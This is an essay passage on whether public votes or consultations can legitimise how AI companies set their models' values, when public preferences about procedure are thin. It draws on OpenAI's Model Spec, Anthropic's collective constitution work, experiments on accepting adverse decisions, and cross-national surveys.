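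The wish to delegate with a safeguard seems the most likely of the wishes that make up stealth democracy to be a settled preference. It explains why people in several countries want experts to advise but not rule, why secrecy puts people off, and why people give so little credit for openness. It also fits people's strong dislike of leaders who profit from their position, because a person who fears being cheated has a lasting reason to want a way of checking. The preference for rule by experts looks much thinner, since it weakens when a question describes what the experts would do.

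We can still only guess that people's preference for the safeguard is settled, because participants in these experiments answered questions about imaginary decisions and weren't asked what they would give up to keep the right to look. Even a firm preference may protect people poorly if they can't tell a real safeguard from a fake one. In the flats, an owner may insist for twenty years that the accounts stay open to inspection without realising that the folder in the caretaker's office is empty.

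## What shallow agreement would mean for public approval of AI values

The companies that make leading AI models publish rules for how those models should behave. Some researchers, and some of the companies, think the public should help choose these rules or approve the way companies choose them. Public approval is called ratification when people treat it as making a procedure or its result legitimate. If most views about procedure are thin, a vote in favour may give a procedure less authority than one would expect from the vote count.

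### Who writes the values now

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec. In October 2026 it reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI justified the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) by arguing that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

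According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Developers who build products on a model can direct it within those boundaries, and users can direct it within whatever limits remain. In the block of flats, the equivalent would be a managing agent who writes the house rules, posts them in the hall and lets each owner choose the colour of her front door.

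Anthropic calls the document that sets out values for its Claude models a constitution. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, describe the 2023 version as a short list of principles that drew on the UN's declaration of human rights and the work of AI labs. The public generally had no part in choosing these principles.

### Two attempts to ask the public

Anthropic tried involving the public that year in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans voted online on short statements about how an AI model should behave, and could add their own. Anthropic turned the results into a constitution and trained an experimental model on it. It later added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that the project included only US citizens.

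*Collective alignment* (2025) describes an OpenAI study of roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries, though about a third lived in the United States and all had to read English. OpenAI chose requests to which people might reasonably want different answers. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 of these requests, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking.

An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec as written. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. If OpenAI counted agreement one pair of answers at a time, random rankings would have matched half the time, so 80% is less impressive than it sounds. OpenAI also acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably affected how the model read the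 Spec. Some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified its guidance on political content but declined or put off changes on tailored political messages and erotica. OpenAI says its reviewers had to consider risks that participants could not see while judging one conversation at a time, such as political persuasion on a huge scale. That concern is reasonable, but OpenAI made the final decisions without checking the final proposals with the participants.

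In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it wants AI that more people can "help shape". The participants did help shape the Spec, as an owner helps shape the house rules by filling in the agent's questionnaire. But both companies mainly asked people what AI should do, which is a question of policy. An owner may like every rule on the agent's list and still object to the agent writing it. Similarly, 80% agreement with the Spec's contents can't show that people approve of OpenAI deciding them.

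OpenAI has also tried to measure how much people care. Participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could write and rate their own. These ratings can at least distinguish mild preferences from strong ones. But participants didn't have to give anything up to choose a 10 over a 2, so the ratings can't show what they would sacrifice to get the answer they want.

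### An experiment in which everyone lost

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI system could help people accept decisions they disliked. The researchers recruited 181 Americans online to vote on three proposals about work: setting a minimum wage of $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and giving priority to domestic applicants.

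About half the participants had first spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Another AI model read the transcripts and predicted how much each interviewee would support each proposal. About 82% of its predictions matched what interviewees had said earlier.

The researchers used these predictions to make a display in which a small figure stood for each interviewee, placed according to predicted support for the proposal. The display therefore showed opinions that a model had inferred, not real votes. Participants who saw the display could click on a figure to read about that person's life and hear clips from the interview. They had to look at three people, one with low predicted support, one with medium and one with high.

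| Group | AI interview | Saw the display | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 42 |
| B | Yes | No | 48 |
| C | No | Yes | 44 |
| D | No | No | 47 |

Fulay and colleagues had everyone vote and then learn that the decision had gone against them, because people examine a procedure's fairness most closely when they dislike the result.

The table below gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers usually vary.

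| What people reported | Effect of the display | Effect of the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision came about | 0.77 | No clear effect |
| Trust in the decision | 0.71 | No clear effect |
| Willingness to abide by it | 0.34, not statistically clear | No clear effect |
| Feeling heard | 0.29, not statistically clear | 0.51 |

Expressing a view made participants feel heard but did not clearly increase their trust in the decision. Seeing other people's views did increase it, even though participants did not come to favour the policies more. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes a good procedure can help people accept decisions they disagree with.

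The display and the interview did not work well together, though. The figures in the table describe people who had only one or the other. Among people who had the interview, the display raised trust by only about 0.18 (0.71 − 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interview made people feel more invested, so losing hurt more. Theiss-Morse made a similar prediction about people who plead with a decision maker and then don't get their way. Each group had fewer than 50 people, so this finding needs repeating.

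The comparison also favors the display, because people in group D voted, saw the result and learned almost nothing else. One of them called the process "some bull". Almost any explanation might have helped them. The Swedish students in de Fine Licht's experiments accepted decisions more readily when they were just given reasons.

The way the researchers made the losses believable is more worrying. They selected the interviewees in each display so that supporters of the higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw the reverse. One participant suspected that the percentages were not real, but felt reassured after hearing their own recorded voice. This is a legitimate way to run an experiment, but it shows that a display of genuine voices can raise trust without giving people a fair picture of public opinion, and a company could use the same method with worse intentions.

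Fulay and colleagues also interviewed 22 of the participants. One, from group B, described trust that depended entirely on winning. This person would conclude that "they must have listened" after a favorable decision, but wouldn't feel heard after an unfavorable one. Every decision in the experiment had gone against participants, so this person was probably describing a general attitude rather than what had happened in the experiment. The remark can't show how common the attitude is, because it came from one person and the experiment had no winners to compare with the losers.

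Others set different conditions. One participant said a bare majority was "not a reason" and wanted to know whether the policy would be good for business. Another would respect the result but wanted to be able to protest and write letters. Participants generally thought AI should collect and organise opinions but were reluctant to let it make the final decision.

### What is decided counts for more than who decides

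While Fulay and colleagues studied decisions about work, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked about AI directly in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of hypothetical plans for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. A plan could aim at people's safety or at innovation, come from governments or technology firms, and apply nationally or internationally.

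People chose plans aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than plans aimed at innovation. Whether governments or firms would write the rules made a difference of only about 3 points, and whether the rules would be national or international mattered about as little.

The preference for governments was also less steady than the preference for safety, which did not clearly change between sets of questions. Lundgren and Tallberg varied which of the three subjects came first. Compared with the first set of questions, people's preference for governments was 4 points stronger in the second and about 3 points stronger in the third. Since the average was about 3 points, the preference must have been only about 1 point in the first set.

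People also chose the first plan shown 55.8% of the time, nearly 12 points more often than the second. A plan's position on the screen therefore affected choices about four times as much as who would write the rules. Because the plans appeared in random order, this habit doesn't distort the averages, but many people were evidently not choosing with much care.

This is fairly good evidence that preferences about who should regulate AI are thin, but the experiment probably understates how much people care. Some people may distrust technology firms because they expect firms to neglect safety. Participants were told what each plan aimed to do, which removed much of that reason for caring who wrote it. The options were also crude, with no elected representatives, independent experts or citizen panel.

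Preferences also differed between countries, which the small average does not show. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred governments, Brazilians slightly preferred firms, and Indians and South Africans showed no clear preference.

When people rated the plans one at a time, even the less popular ones scored above the midpoint on average. In a yes-or-no vote, people might well have approved rules written by governments, and in a separate vote they might have approved rules written by firms.

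Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's findings suggest another problem for a vote, although they did not study who should decide. They analysed short statements by 1,500 people about how AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49%, but some people wanted the consensus of experts, others wanted every side of an argument, and a few wanted unpopular views that they thought others were suppressing. If the public voted for "truthful AI", whoever interpreted "truthful" would still have most of the decision to make.

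Some of these people also worried about who was influencing AI models, and named designers, companies, governments and religious bodies as possible sources of bias. This worry resembles the dislike of self-serving decision makers that Hibbing and Theiss-Morse found. It isn't a preference for any particular procedure, though, and the answers were brief and reflected whatever was on people's minds.

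### The argument that thin preferences undermine ratification

Suppose a company puts its way of choosing AI values to a public vote and wins. A critic could argue that the vote settles very little:

1. Public approval makes a procedure legitimate only if it expresses something that people are committed to.
2. A thin preference is not a commitment, because a change in wording, time, results or cost can reverse it.
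3. Most people's preferences about how to set AI values are thin.
4. A vote counts thin preferences and firm ones alike.
5. So winning a vote does not, by itself, make the procedure legitimate.

It is plausible that most of these preferences are thin, but most of the evidence comes from research on governments, and some of it suggests firmer preferences. German supporters of European integration became less keen on referendums after Brexit, but most of their support for referendums survived, and people in many countries are reluctant to give up elections. Views about how a company should choose its model's values are unlikely to be firmer, because hardly anyone has had to think about that question, while people have had years to form views about elections and referendums.

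The claim about commitment is easier to dispute. If Converse was right, many voters have no settled opinion on the policies that divide the parties, yet few people conclude that elections give governments no authority. If unsettled opinions are a reason to reject a vote on AI values, they seem to be a reason to reject most elections too.

The critic can answer that elections have protections that a single vote lacks. Rival parties campaign against the government, and voters who chose it on a whim can remove it a few years later. A company that holds one vote can write the question, pick the date and decide whether to hold another. Thin preferences are dangerous in those conditions because whoever asks the question can strongly influence the answer. This version of the argument seems much harder to answer, since it doesn't require every voter to be committed, only that the company not control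 the vote that is supposed to authorise it.

Even a firm majority would not satisfy Kazeev and Phan (2026). In *Position*, they argue that AI models should meet a fixed standard of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room for different values above it. They say a fair negotiation among people whose values fall below this standard may endorse those values. This is a good reason not to treat public approval as sufficient. But people who all want truthful AI still disagree about what truth requires, so somebody would have to interpret the standard, and the public could reasonably ask who.

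### Handing over the decision on purpose

Someone who knows little about AI and leaves its values to others may be making a sensible choice. A homeowner who can't mend a roof can still think carefully about which surveyor to trust. Her choice of surveyor isn't thin just because she would accept either slate or felt. On this view, the critic should look for commitment in people's choice of whom to trust rather than in their opinions about particular AI values.

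The reply works for people who have chosen a particular delegate and know how to take back the authority they gave. Research on governments suggests that many people want to delegate with a safeguard, and this may be one of their more settled preferences. But support for experts in VanderMolen's survey weakened when the questions became more precise, so "leave it to the experts" is often weak evidence that a person has chosen anyone. A survey about AI values could check this by describing the delegate in detail, including who pays them, and asking what would make people withdraw their support.

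### Relying on the chance to object

Legitimacy may also not require active approval. Most apartment owners have never endorsed their building's rule about bicycles in the hall, but they could challenge it at the next meeting, and that may be enough to make it legitimate. The participant in Fulay and colleagues' experiment who wanted to be able to protest seems to have held a similar view, as do the others who asked for ways to revise a proposal or vote again. Thin preferences would matter less under this view, because only people who felt strongly would need to act.

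For this to work, objections must be able to change something. Anyone may complain about the Model Spec, but OpenAI decides how to respond. Silence is also hard to interpret, because people may be content, may never have heard of the document, or may each expect somebody else to read it. The experiments on transparency suggest that people take access for granted until they learn that someone has withheld it. If nobody is checking, a company can go far wrong before anyone objects.

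### Asking people who have had time to think

A company could instead ask a panel of citizens chosen by lottery to study the question for several weekends. The panel members would at least know what they were approving, so their views might change less afterwards.

Lundgren and Tallberg's survey provides some support for this, since people who answered all three factual questions about AI correctly had a stronger preference for governments over firms. But they may have differed from the other respondents in many ways, so knowledge may not be the cause. The German experiment by Goldberg and colleagues is less encouraging, since reading and discussing arguments had little detectable effect on which procedures people preferred. Nobody has shown that a panel's views about AI values would last longer or survive a disappointing result.

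As the members of a panel learn more about a subject, they become less like the people they are supposed to represent. Suppose that 50% of the public supports a procedure, and that support on a representative panel rises from 50% to 80% over three weekends. The company has learned what the public might think if everyone spent three weekends on the subject. But they haven't, and half of them still don't support the procedure.

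The public may not need to share a panel's conclusion if it trusts the panel to reach one. But that trust is itself a preference about procedure, and it could be as thin as the public's other preferences about procedure. A panel's role is easier to defend if it advises the public before a vote, or advises a body that people can remove.

### An imagined vote, put to the four tests

In an example with invented figures, a company proposes that a randomly chosen panel should set its AI model's values every two years, and 700 of every 1,000 voters say yes. Researchers then return to the same people and apply the four tests of depth.

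| Test | What the researchers find | Yes voters still in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 650 of the 1,000 would also have approved a plan to let the company's own experts decide | 700 |
| Time | A year later 700 say yes again, but 125 people have switched each way | 575 |
| Unwelcome results | The panel bans tailored political messages. Of the 575, 200 dislike the ban, and 80 of them turn against the panel | 495 |
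| Cost | The panel would add $2 a month to the price. Of the 495, 195 would rather do without it | 300 |

At least 350 people (700 + 650 − 1,000) would have approved either plan. They may find both acceptable, so they aren't necessarily confused. But the company could have won a vote for its own experts just as it won one for the panel, so its choice of which plan to put on the ballot mattered more than the vote.

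The panel's true support is not necessarily 30%, because someone who refuses to pay $2 may pay 50 cents, and some of the people who changed their minds within the year may have learned something about panels. Of the 200 people who disliked the ban, 120 (60%) still supported the panel. Of these figures, this is the most direct measure of whether people accept defeat, and a company could learn more from it about whether its procedure would survive an unpopular decision than from the original 700.

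The same tests should apply to the 300 people who voted no. If only 40 of them still objected a year later and would cancel a subscription over it, their opposition would be even thinner than the support. The vote would be poor evidence that the public is committed to the panel, but the follow-up would be good evidence that few voters object strongly. That might reasonably satisfy someone who thinks legitimacy requires a real chance to object, provided the 40 have somewhere to take their objection, but it should not satisfy someone who thinks legitimacy requires active endorsement.

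### Companies are not governments, and the world is not an electorate

Nearly all the research on process preferences concerns governments, and public approval could be easier or harder for a company to win. A company openly expects to profit from its product. If people mainly want decision makers who can't gain from their decisions, they may distrust a company's procedure however well it is designed. Consulting them without giving them any power could then make them angrier, as it did in Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's experiment. On the other hand, people may expect less of a company than of a government, and so not mind.

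Leaving a company is also easier than leaving a country, so some users who dislike a model's values can object by switching to another. But continuing to use a model is weak evidence of approval when an employer has chosen it or every rival has similar rules. People who never use a model may still have to live with its effects, and they can't object by switching.

A worldwide public raises a different problem. Losers in a national election usually share a political system with the winners and can hope to win next time, but no such system connects users of an AI model in Brazil with those in Germany. Lundgren and Tallberg found that the two countries leaned in opposite directions on whether firms or governments should write the rules. In a worldwide vote, one region could also outvote another on every question. Most studies of whether people accept defeat come from the United States and Europe,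 so they are weak evidence of how people elsewhere would react.

A company can let users change how a model behaves, which allows a compromise that laws often don't. A country can't easily have two systems of income tax, for example. OpenAI has suggested that it could eventually offer several sets of defaults reflecting different values. Someone who lost a vote about the default tone of political answers could then choose another setting. For anything users can change, this would make losing easier to accept and a thin majority less worrying. It wouldn't help with disputes about the firm boundaries, which apply to everyone.
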